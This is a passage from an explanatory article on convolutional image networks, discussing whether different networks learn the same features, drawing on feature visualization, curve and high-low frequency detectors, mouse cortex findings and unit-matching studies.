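# Whether convolutional networks learn the same features, and whether deeper ones are more interpretable

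## Convolutional networks, their units and how units are visualized

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that processes an image through a series of layers, each of which slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer before it. Its designers choose how many layers and filters it has, and training on labelled photographs sets the numbers inside the filters. During the 2010s such networks became the standard method for recognising objects in photographs, and researchers found components inside them that respond to recognisable things such as curves, fur or wheels. Some researchers hold that the same features form in different networks. Others have found that a network's design affects how easily people can interpret its components, and that the components of networks with more layers are easier to interpret.

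### From an image to activation maps

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid with three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC) give the example of a 32 × 32 pixel image, stored as 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, and a 5 × 5 × 3 filter, which covers a patch of five by five pixels in all three colours. The filter has 75 weights *w* and a bias *b*. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the 75 image values *x* beneath them, sums the products and adds the bias to get *w*ᵀ*x* + *b*. The result is high where the patch matches the pattern in the weights. The filter fits into 28 positions along each side of the image, so sliding it over the whole image produces a 28 × 28 grid of results, called an activation map. Six filters produce six maps, which form a 28 × 28 × 6 input to the next layer, so that layer's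 filters have six channels instead of three.

Reusing one filter at every position greatly reduces the number of weights. In Stanford's course notes on these networks, a single neuron connected to every value of a 200 × 200 colour image needs 120,000 weights, whereas the filter above needs 75 for an image of any size. Reuse also allows a filter that detects a curve to detect it anywhere in the image.

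Two further operations usually come between convolutions. A rectifier (ReLU) replaces every negative result with zero. Pooling shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. With each layer, a value depends on a larger area of the original image, called its receptive field. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) point out in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* that two layers of 3 × 3 filters in a row cover 5 × 5 pixels, and three cover 7 × 7, with no pooling between them. Pooling enlarges the receptive field further. Later layers can therefore respond to larger patterns, built from those that earlier layers detected. At the end, a classifier turns the last maps into one score per class.

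A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one filter and the map it produces across the image. Other names for it include neuron, channel, filter and feature map. A unit produces a grid of activations for each image, and researchers often average over the grid when they want a single number for how strongly the image activates the unit. A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a combination of units, responds to.

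### Five architectures

Most of the evidence on both questions comes from five families of network. The oldest is AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose contest version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, followed by three fully connected layers. According to the paper's reprint in *Communications of the ACM*, an entry built on AlexNet failed to include the correct class in its top five predictions for 15.3% of the 2012 contest's test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

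VGG is named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group. Simonyan and Zisserman tested how depth affects accuracy by increasing the number of weight layers from 11 to 19 while keeping the rest of the design fixed, with 3 × 3 filters almost throughout. Error fell as layers were added and levelled off at 19.

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, won the 2014 contest. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (*Going Deeper with Convolutions*, 2014) built it from modules that apply filters of three sizes and a pooling branch to the same input in parallel, then stack the resulting maps. The last module's branches have 384, 384, 128 and 128 channels, 1,024 in all.

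Simply adding layers soon stopped improving networks. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained a plain 34-layer network that had a higher error than its 18-layer counterpart (28.5% against 27.9%). It also did worse on the training images, so overfitting could not be the cause. Their solution, ResNet, adds shortcut connections, so that a block of layers computes a correction F(*x*) to its input *x* and outputs F(*x*) + *x*. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error dropped to 25.0% while the 18-layer network's stayed at 27.9%, and the team went on to train networks of up to 152 layers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) extended the idea of short paths in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*. In their DenseNet, each layer receives the maps of every earlier layer in its block, stacked rather than summed, and adds only a few new ones,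 32 in the ImageNet versions. In the 121-layer version, 512 maps enter the last block and its 16 layers add 32 each, giving a final width of 1,024 maps.

| Network | Year | Layers with weights | Width of the last convolutional stage (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 256 |
| VGG | 2014 | 16 or 19 in the common versions | 512 |
| InceptionV1 | 2014 | 22 | 1,024 |
| ResNet | 2015 | 18 to 152 | 512 (18 and 34 layers); 2,048 (50 layers and more) |
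| DenseNet | 2016 | 121 to 264 | 1,024 (121 layers) to 2,688 (264 layers) |

The layer counts follow a convention. Szegedy and colleagues count 22 layers in GoogLeNet by including only layers with parameters along the path from input to output. Including pooling layers gives 27, and counting every separate building block gives about 100. The networks in the table also differ in much besides depth. From AlexNet to ResNet-152, the number of layers grows nineteenfold, the width of the last stage grows eightfold, and the way layers are connected changes.

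### Two meanings of "deep"

Writers on these networks use "deeper" for two comparisons, which many summaries confuse. Network depth is the number of layers in a network, so ResNet-152 is deeper than AlexNet. Layer position is how far along a network a layer lies, so AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer is deeper than its first.

Researchers agree that early layers respond to simple features such as edges and curves, while later ones respond to features such as floppy ears or wheels. These examples come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on understanding a network by studying its units and weights. The progression appears in both 8-layer and 152-layer networks, but it leaves open whether late units are any easier to understand in the deeper network. An early layer in one network can also be farther from the input than a late layer in another. InceptionV1's module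 3b, which Olah and colleagues count as an early layer, ends seven layers from the input, farther than the last of AlexNet's five convolutional layers.

A paper can switch between the two meanings within a page. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, which matched units to labelled visual concepts, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) write that "deeper architectures seem to have greater interpretability", which compares networks. Shortly afterwards they observe that detectors for objects and scenes become more common in the higher layers of each network. They conclude from this comparison of layers that "higher network depth" encourages more complex concepts, although claims about networks and claims about layers need separate evidence.

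Textbooks also use "depth" in a third, unrelated sense. In the Stanford notes it can mean the third dimension of a stack of activation maps, which is the number of channels. Researchers who compare architectures generally call that number the layer's width.

### Natural exemplars and feature visualizations

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation on each, and look at the photographs that activate it most. These are the unit's natural exemplars. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, took exemplars from ImageNet's validation images and tested on people whether such photographs or synthetic images explain a unit better. Exemplars are real, varied inputs, and one can look further down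 the ranking to see what activates the unit only moderately. Their weakness is that things occur together in photographs. If every top image shows a dog on a lawn, the exemplars alone cannot show whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass.

Feature visualization tries to separate cause from company by making an image from scratch. Training a network holds the images fixed and changes the weights; here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The procedure looks for the image

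$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\big[\,a_k(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big],$$

where *a*ₖ(*x*) is the activation of unit *k* on image *x*, averaged over its map, *R*(*x*) is a regularisation term that is large for images unlike natural ones, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. Because every operation in the network is differentiable (or near enough), a computer can work out in which direction to nudge each pixel so that the bracketed quantity rises. It starts from random noise, takes a small step along that gradient, and repeats.

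*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this to whole classes. It started from a blank image and maximised the network's score for a class such as "goose", with the squared size of the pixel values as a penalty. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) applied the method to the channels inside InceptionV1, using 2,560 steps for each picture.

Without a regulariser, the method fails by filling the image with noise and fine repetitive patterns that strongly activate the unit but do not appear in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They trace part of the problem to pooling and to filters that move several pixels at a time, both of which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but they do not claim a full explanation.

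They sort the remedies into three families. The first penalises fine detail directly, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at each step, but this also discourages real edges. The second shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step. In effect, this maximises the average of *a*ₖ(τ(*x*)) over small transformations τ, which gives no advantage to patterns that work only at one exact alignment. The third uses a model trained on natural images and searches only among images that are plausible under that model. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but it may be unclear whether a detail came from the unit or from the model of natural images.

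Every visualization therefore depends on both the unit and the regulariser. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new regularisers on the grounds that earlier images were less recognisable, but a more recognisable image is not necessarily a more accurate picture of the network. Borowski and colleagues say the results may be "equal parts art and engineering as they are science". They also report the criticism that images that maximise a unit's activation can miss what drives it to, say, 70% of its maximum.

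A single optimised picture can also mislead by showing only part of what a unit responds to. For unit 143 in InceptionV1's module 4a, the plain procedure produced something like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, with an added term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and their common feature was fur. The exemplars supported this, as they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

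### Directions, polysemantic units and superposition

So far each unit has stood on its own. A layer with *n* units describes an image by *n* activations, however, and one can just as well ask what a mixture of them responds to. A direction is such a mixture, a weighted combination of the units in one layer:

$$f_v(x) = v_1 a_1(x) + v_2 a_2(x) + \dots + v_n a_n(x).$$

A single unit is the simplest direction, with one weight equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Feature visualization works for any direction, with *f*ᵥ replacing *a*ₖ. Olah and colleagues treat features as directions in general, and often find that a single unit is enough.

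A unit often responds to one kind of thing, but not always. Unit 55 of InceptionV1's module 4e, one of 832 in that module, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues reject the explanation that these share a hidden element, such as roundness or shine, because the visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Units with varied exemplars are not always polysemantic. For example, another InceptionV1 unit responds to dog heads facing either left or right, which look quite different but are views of the same thing.

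Polysemantic units make a network much harder to interpret. If two connected units each respond to five unrelated features, the single small set of weights between them covers 25 pairings of features, which nobody can inspect one by one.

The same network shows one way such units may arise. Module 4c contains a unit for cars, which responds to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such unit. Its weights spread the car feature over several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. They think this frees units for other uses.

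A layer that stores more features than it has units relies on those features rarely occurring together. Suppose two units, whose outputs may be negative, store three features as directions 120° apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a rectifier sets to zero. The two units therefore store three features without loss when only one is present. When two features are present at once, they interfere, and each reads 0.5. Larger layers have far more room, because although only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular in *n* dimensions, the number that are almost perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. On this account, photographs that contain both a car and a dog are uncommon enough for the next layer to recover either one.

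The cat-and-car unit and the scattered car feature both come from InceptionV1, as do most findings from feature visualization. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published pictures for every channel of that network. Olah and colleagues took their main examples from it, although they suspect that similar features form across models. Borowski and colleagues chose it for their experiments because earlier work had used it. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, has moderate depth and uses modules that the other four families lack. Findings about its curves, dog heads and mixed car features may therefore not apply to other networks.

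## The view that the same features form across networks

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," which they call universality. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They also claim that features are the basic units of neural networks and that researchers can work out how circuits operate from their weights. They describe all three claims as speculative and compare them with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists kept two of Schwann's claims and dropped the third, that cells form much as crystals do. Olah and colleagues think a bold claim can be worth stating even if it may turn out to be false.

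The argument for this view starts with the first layer. Few researchers dispute that in networks trained on natural images, this layer learns Gabor filters, small patterns of light and dark stripes that respond to edges at a particular angle. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be unsurprising for different networks to form the same ones. And if two networks have the same features in several layers, one would expect their weights to connect those features in the same way.

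That reasoning still needs evidence, because every first layer receives pixel values, while a later layer receives the outputs of the units before it. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, point out that these units form a different, random arrangement in each network. Two networks could therefore share their edge filters but combine them into different features.

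### Seven arguments that a unit detects curves

Researchers need to know what a feature is in one network before they can look for it in another. Olah and colleagues make their fullest case for the curve detectors in InceptionV1's module 3b. Curves are a useful test because they lie between features that researchers broadly accept, such as edges, and features that many doubt, such as ears and faces.

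The units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. They form a family whose members respond to the same curve at different orientations and together cover the full circle. Units for circles, spirals and S-shapes do not count as curve detectors, since they use curves as parts of another shape. The essay gives seven arguments that the family detects curves:

1. Feature visualizations of the units show curves, which is evidence that curves cause the response and do not merely accompany it.
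2. The ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most strongly contain curves at the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. The researchers drew artificial curves with many orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. Each unit responded only near its own orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners did not activate it strongly.
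4. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one unit, its response gradually faded and the next unit in the family began to respond.
5. The weights leading into a unit amount to a procedure for detecting curves.
6. The later units that draw on curve detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles, spirals and curved surfaces.
7. The researchers set all the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their account of how the original works, and it behaved much like the original.

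The fifth argument depends on reading individual weights. Many inputs to a full curve detector come from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, each connected to it by a 5 × 5 grid of weights. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the full detector adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the longer one. When they have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern rotates with the full detector's orientation.

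Exemplars depend on the choice of images and visualizations depend on a regulariser. The arguments from weights depend on neither, so the three kinds of evidence are stronger together than any one alone. Some doubt remains because many of the smaller weights are unexplained, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a rare second kind of image might also activate the units. They consider the evidence comparable to what neuroscientists accept for neurons, but all of it concerns one network.

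### Counterparts in other networks

As evidence for universality, Olah and colleagues show matching units from four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, a revised ResNet with 50 layers. Each contains curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which are described below. They also saw a couple of low-level features form in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks that they trained themselves, and in models trained on Places365, a set of about 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. ImageNet's classes, by contrast, are mostly objects. Olah and colleagues call their evidence "anecdotal" because they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks. They do not repeat the seven arguments for each unit.

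High-low frequency detectors are a harder case than curves, because few people would have guessed that they exist. Each one responds when one side of its receptive field contains a fine pattern (high frequency) and the other a smooth or coarse one (low frequency). *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article from the same project, describes fifteen in InceptionV1's module 3a. One responds strongly to a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background, and to the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen. The units often respond at the edge of an object, but a change of texture within one object can be enough.

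The weights again show how the units work. The strongest inputs to each detector come from two groups of earlier units, one that responds to fine patterns in general and one that responds to coarse patterns. The fine group has positive weights on one side of the detector's field and negative weights on the other, and the coarse group has the reverse. Rotating this arrangement gives a detector for another orientation. In the next module, eight of the twenty units most strongly connected to these detectors help find boundaries.

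To check whether the two groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights with a few components. Here, each component pairs a mixture of earlier units with a map of where that mixture excites or inhibits the later unit. One of the two components responded to artificial high-frequency patterns and the other to low-frequency ones, both almost regardless of the pattern's angle.

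The researchers then found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, as single units in each network. The layers containing these detectors all lie between 29% and 33% of the way through their networks, even though the networks differ greatly in depth. An AlexNet trained on Places contained candidate detectors for three orientations.

Curve detectors have since been found in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them through a mechanism called attention instead of the usual stack of convolutions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in the network's second layer each respond to curves at a specific angle and together cover the range of angles. This makes it less likely that curve detectors are a by-product of convolutional design, although the comparison covers only one kind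 of feature.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examines InceptionV1's curve detectors with a model that can assign a small group of directions, instead of a single direction, to one feature. One group stayed active for curves at every orientation and reconstructed the whole range, and three patterns of variation accounted for 89% of its variance. On this account, the network represents orientation as one continuous quantity, and each curve unit covers only part of the range. Two networks could then represent curves in the same way but divide the orientations differently among their units, so a search for identical units would understate how much they share.

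### What a proof would require

The examples given by Olah and colleagues do not meet their own standard for showing that networks learn the same features. Earlier researchers had found highly correlated units in different networks, but units can be correlated even when their features differ in an important way. For example, if one network has a unit for fur texture and another has a unit for whole dog bodies, the two would be correlated across ImageNet because photographs of dogs contain fur. A close-up of a fur coat would activate the fur unit but not the dog unit.

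To make a rigorous case for this view, researchers would first have to work out exactly what several features are, then show that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models. To extend the claim to circuits, they would also have to find analogous features across several layers of each model and show that similar weights connect them.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* partly supports this view. Factorising the weights of AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 produced the same pair of components as in InceptionV1, one for high frequencies and one for low, with nearly symmetric weights. Similar components appeared even in networks without the narrow layer that InceptionV1 has just before the filters in question. This helps to answer the objection that the narrow layer, which itself resembles a factorisation, might have produced the result.

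The comparison covers only one family of units near the input and the weights leading into them. It also started with units already known from InceptionV1 and looked for counterparts in other networks, which can show that a feature recurs but not what share of a network's features do. Olah and colleagues leave open whether the low-level cases are "the exception or the rule".

According to the essay, how far the claim holds affects what researchers should study. If universality is true in its strongest sense, they could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues compare this case to a world in which every species had cells with entirely different parts, where studying cells in general would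 make little sense, but they do not think it would be fatal to the study of circuits. In between, some lessons would carry over from one model to another and researchers would have to learn others from scratch.

The strong version and the in-between one both predict that basic features near the input will recur, so the curve and frequency detectors are not evidence for one over the other. The two versions differ on later layers, where units respond to dog heads and cars.

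### A prediction about brains

If universality holds among artificial networks, biological ones might develop similar features too. Neuroscientists already believe that some biological neurons detect curves. Olah and colleagues proposed a more demanding test, in which researchers would find a feature in an artificial network that was unknown in biology and then discover it in a brain. They wrote that success would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

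Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) described neurons that resemble them. The team showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet while recording from the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process input from the eyes. They then trained a small convolutional network on the recordings to predict each neuron's response to any image. This let them search for images that excite a neuron by testing candidates on the model, which is far faster than testing them on a living animal.

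For each neuron, they first synthesised the most exciting image. They then generated twenty others that differed from each other as much as possible, while the model predicted at least 85% of the maximum response for each. As in feature visualizations that reward diversity, whatever stays constant across the images is taken to be what the neuron requires for a strong response. The next day the team showed the images to the same mice. Among 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat below the prediction.

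Many of the neurons had a receptive field divided into two parts. The response stayed strong across different crops of the same texture in one part, while it depended on a fixed pattern in the other. To test this, the team compared images in which only one part varied with images that treated the whole field as texture. In living mice, the two-part images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, and the all-texture images produced 31%.

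In 76.5% of 1,200 randomly selected neurons, the texture part also responded best to higher frequencies than the fixed part. The team then took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with striped patterns. According to the model, 99.1% of neurons responded most to an image with a boundary in it, and for 39.2% the two sides of the boundary differed only in frequency. Andreas Tolias, one of the neuroscientists, said in a University of Göttingen press release that these are the signals needed to separate an object from its background.

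Ding and colleagues write that this arrangement "closely parallels" the detectors in artificial networks. The parallel is good evidence for universality because their method did not start from those detectors and they confirmed the two-part structure in living animals. However, the resemblance is incomplete, because the coarse half of a mouse neuron's field responds to one particular pattern, while InceptionV1's units combine general high- and low-frequency components. The comparison appears in the paper's discussion, so the study did not set out to test the 2020 suggestion. The team also acknowledges that a finding about mice does not settle what happens in primates.

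### Whether the training task matters

The claim covers tasks as well as models, and the evidence across tasks is less favourable. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted how many labelled visual concepts the units of a network matched. They kept the architecture close to AlexNet and varied the training task. Besides networks trained on labelled photographs, they examined ten self-supervised ones, whose training tasks come from the images or video themselves and need no human labels. These tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, adding colour to greyscale images and predicting the sound that accompanies a video frame.

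The self-supervised networks formed many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent the concepts that a task requires. Texture may be enough to add colour to a photograph. Recognising people and cars helps to predict a sound, and the sound network did form some object detectors. The colorization network formed almost no colour detectors, but this reflects its data as much as its task, because the images it trained on had no colour to detect.

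Zhou and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve self-supervised networks and found the same pattern. They also trained an 18-layer ResNet to caption photographs, and many object detectors emerged. Object detectors can therefore form without object labels, although captions name objects too. Among networks trained on labels, those trained to recognise scenes formed more unique detectors than those trained to recognise objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street involves recognising many objects.

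Zhou and colleagues also followed individual units through fine-tuning, in which a trained network continues training on a new dataset. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept the same concept. When they fine-tuned a Places-trained network on ImageNet, 135 did. In the first network, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in Places categories such as pasture and corral. In the second, several units became dog detectors.

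| What the 117 changed units kept, from ImageNet to Places | Units |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colour | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

The share of units that kept their concept, just over half, probably overstates how much two separately trained networks would have in common. Fine-tuning starts from finished weights, so a unit that keeps its concept has not formed it again independently. But a new label may overstate how much a unit has changed, because the label is only the best match on a fixed list of concepts, and units switched labels several times during fine-tuning before settling. All but 8 of the 117 changed units still detected something recognisably similar to what they had detected before.

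Zhou and colleagues also trained three more AlexNets on scenes, each from different random starting weights. All developed similar numbers of detectors, but this does not show that the networks learned the same ones.

These results don't directly contradict the evidence on curves, because the comparisons between tasks used the last convolutional layer, while the curve evidence comes from earlier layers. The labels cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, but not simple shapes such as curves. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that these labels match only a minority of the interpretable units in the lowest layer. Early features may therefore be common to many tasks while late ones depend on the task.

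### Shared weights in VGG-type networks

Guth and Ménard tested this possibility without interpreting any unit. They compared the weights of VGG-type networks, separating how a convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions in the image from how it combines input channels.

To study the spatial filters, Guth and Ménard trained an 11-layer VGG with enlarged 7 × 7 filters on ImageNet. For each layer, they computed the covariance of the grids of spatial weights, a table that records which positions in the grid tend to vary together. The leading eigenvectors of this table are the patterns that account for most of the variation among the filters. From the second layer onwards, nearly the same patterns appeared in every layer. They also appeared with 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters, on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, and even after training on randomly assigned labels. Because the patterns were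 stable, Guth and Ménard then fixed ten filters (five of the patterns and their negatives) and trained only the weights that combine channels. The network kept most of its performance.

Channel weights are harder to compare. Suppose a layer in one network has a unit for vertical edges followed by one for horizontal edges, and a second network has the same units in reverse order. A later unit that relies mostly on vertical edges might have weights (0.9, 0.1) in the first network and (0.1, 0.9) in the second. The numbers look different, but the two units do the same thing. In practice the units may also be mixtures of each other. Guth and Ménard therefore ran the same images through both networks and looked for the rotation *A* that best maps one layer's activations φ(*x*) onto the other's, φ′(*x*):

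$$\min_{A^{\mathsf T}A=I}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert A\,\varphi(x)-\varphi'(x)\rVert^{2}.$$

A weight vector *w* in the first network then corresponds to *Aw* in the second. After this alignment, they compared the covariance of all the channel weights in a layer, excluding the part they attribute to random initial weights. Their similarity score is 0 for a covariance compared with a randomly rotated copy of itself, and 1 when the match is as close as expected from two samples of the same population of units.

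Guth and Ménard took the similarity between two networks trained on ImageNet from different starting weights as the highest one could expect. Networks trained on different datasets, including two sets of ImageNet classes with no class in common, also had similar channel eigenvectors over a range of layers. The similarity declined steadily towards the classifier, as Guth and Ménard expected, because the last layers have to suit the particular task.

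A network trained to memorise random labels for the same photographs had channel weights with a similarity of only about 0.2 to those of a network trained on the true labels. But two networks trained on different sets of random labels resembled each other closely up to the fifth layer. The kind of task therefore affected the weights well before the last layer, while the particular classes had much less effect.

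Guth and Ménard conclude that a universal encoding of natural images may exist across a sizable range of layers. Their results support universality across datasets more than across models, because all the networks compared have VGG-type designs. Covariances also describe a whole population of units, so a match between them does not imply that any single unit in one network has a counterpart in the other.

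### Shared spatial filters since 2024

*CNN Filter DB* (2022) compares more than 1.4 billion 3 × 3 filters from hundreds of trained networks. The filters were fairly similar across tasks, datasets and architectures, and the most specialised ones were in the last layers.

More recent work concentrates on depthwise separable networks, which split each convolution into two steps. An ordinary layer with 100 input and 200 output channels has 20,000 spatial filters, one for each pair of channels. A depthwise separable layer has only 100, one for each input channel, and then combines their outputs in a pointwise step. This makes the spatial filters easy to study separately.

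Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, propose that these spatial filters tend towards the same general sets whatever the dataset, task or architecture. In an influential 2014 experiment, Yosinski and colleagues had copied layers from a network trained on one half of ImageNet into a network for the other half and frozen them. Performance fell as the copying reached later layers, and many researchers concluded that later layers are specialised. Babaiee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt Tiny, a modern depthwise separable network, copying its spatial filters from man-made to natural classes. Accuracy was 86.9% with and without the copied filters. Using only the filters of the first three layers, repeated throughout the network, also gave 86.9%.

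This is a weaker test of later features than the original, because the network could still relearn how to combine channels. In a second experiment, which is closer to the 2014 one, the team copied all 49 convolutional layers of a ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network, and the network kept 92.5% of its performance. ResNets with 18 and 34 layers lost much more, although they have the same kind of shortcut connections. The 2014 result therefore does not describe all networks, and how specialised later layers are may depend on the network.

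Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, reduced the shared set to eight filters. They trained a model to compress each 7 × 7 filter to a single number and rebuild it, then took 50 evenly spaced examples as candidates. They replaced every filter in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest candidate, rescaled and shifted to fit. They then discarded candidates one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal did the least harm. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about eight remained, and a second round of searching refined the set. Some of the eight resemble standard image-processing tools, such as a small blur and a spot detector. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) relates them to idealised receptive fields from scale-space theory, a mathematical account of images at different levels of blur.

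Replacing all 49,632 filters of the largest ConvNeXt V2 with versions of these eight, without further training, lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 86.3% to 82.8%. The eight filters came from ConvNeXt V2 but also worked in HorNet, which has a substantially different design. A HorNet Tiny trained from scratch with the eight filters frozen reached 81.8%, compared with 82.3% for the original.

Substituting eight random filters reduced the ConvNeXt V2 models to about 0.1% accuracy, but this is weak evidence for the team's view that the chosen eight are special. The remaining weights had adapted to the original filters, so almost any poor substitute would have sharply reduced accuracy. Guth and Ménard cite earlier work in which networks with frozen random spatial filters performed about as well as usual once their channel weights were trained. The substitution experiments do show that trained filters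 lie close to a small common set, but high accuracy after training with that set frozen does not show that a network needs it.

Shared spatial filters are also not the same as shared features in the sense of *Zoom In*. A filter that blurs or finds spots cannot distinguish a dog from a car, which depends heavily on the pointwise weights that combine channels. In 2024, Babaiee and colleagues transferred and froze only the pointwise weights, and accuracy fell for every pair of datasets. It also fell when they moved the weights back into a network training on the same dataset, so the drop may come from the difficulty of training around frozen weights and does not prove that those weights are specialised.

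## The view that networks share some features and not others

Researchers have compared networks by taking every unit in a layer of one and looking for its counterpart in another, rather than starting from a known feature such as a curve detector. They found that some units recur almost exactly and others have no close match, in proportions that vary from layer to layer.

### Matching the units of four networks

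In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet. The networks had a design close to AlexNet's and differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly, so differences in accuracy cannot explain differences between their units.

Because the order of units differs between networks, Li and colleagues had to search for matching pairs. They ran the validation images through the networks and compared each unit *i* in a layer of one network with each unit *j* in the same layer of another. Their measure was the correlation of the two units' activations:

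$$c_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i-\mu_i)(b_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the activations at the same position of the same image, and μ and σ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the activations rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated. It does not depend on how strongly the units respond overall. In the second convolutional layer, one network's unit for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in two other networks averaged about 27.

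Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. Semi-matching gives each unit in the first network its most correlated partner in the second, even if another unit already has that partner. One-to-one matching uses every partner only once and chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose two networks have three units each, with these correlations:

| | Unit X | Unit Y | Unit Z |
|---|---|---|---|
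| Unit A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Unit B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unit C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Semi-matching pairs both A and B with X, and C with Z, for an average of (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.73. One-to-one matching pairs A with X, which leaves Y for B, and the average falls to (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.60. Pairing B with X instead would be worse, because A would then get only 0.3 from Y. The averages differ because the first network has two units for something that the second covers with one. Li and colleagues suspected that this happens in real networks. If one network uses six units to represent faces and another uses five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth unit with one that is almost unrelated.

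The two methods gave the same match for most units in the first layer, conv1. The best pairs had correlations near 1, and the photographs that most activated them looked nearly identical. The worst pairs had correlations of about 0.3 even under semi-matching. The networks were most alike in conv1 and least alike in the fourth layer, conv4.

| Layer | Units | Share with no partner correlated above 0.5 |
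|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

Li and colleagues concluded that some features form reliably across networks, while others are rare and form only in some. When they repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best-matched pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

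The figures could overstate or understate how many features the networks share. Correlated units can still detect different things, as in the example of fur and dogs, so some apparent matches may be false. The comparison also covered only units in the same layer, so a conv4 unit without a match in conv4 might have one in conv3 or conv5. All four networks had the same architecture, and Li and colleagues left networks with other numbers of layers or other layer sizes to future work.

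### Predicting one unit from several others

A unit without a partner may still carry information that the other network has, spread over several units. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a mapping layer that predicts each unit in one network as a weighted sum of the units in another. With *a* and *b* as the two networks' activations and *W* as the table of weights, the mapping minimises

$$\lVert Wa-b\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|.$$

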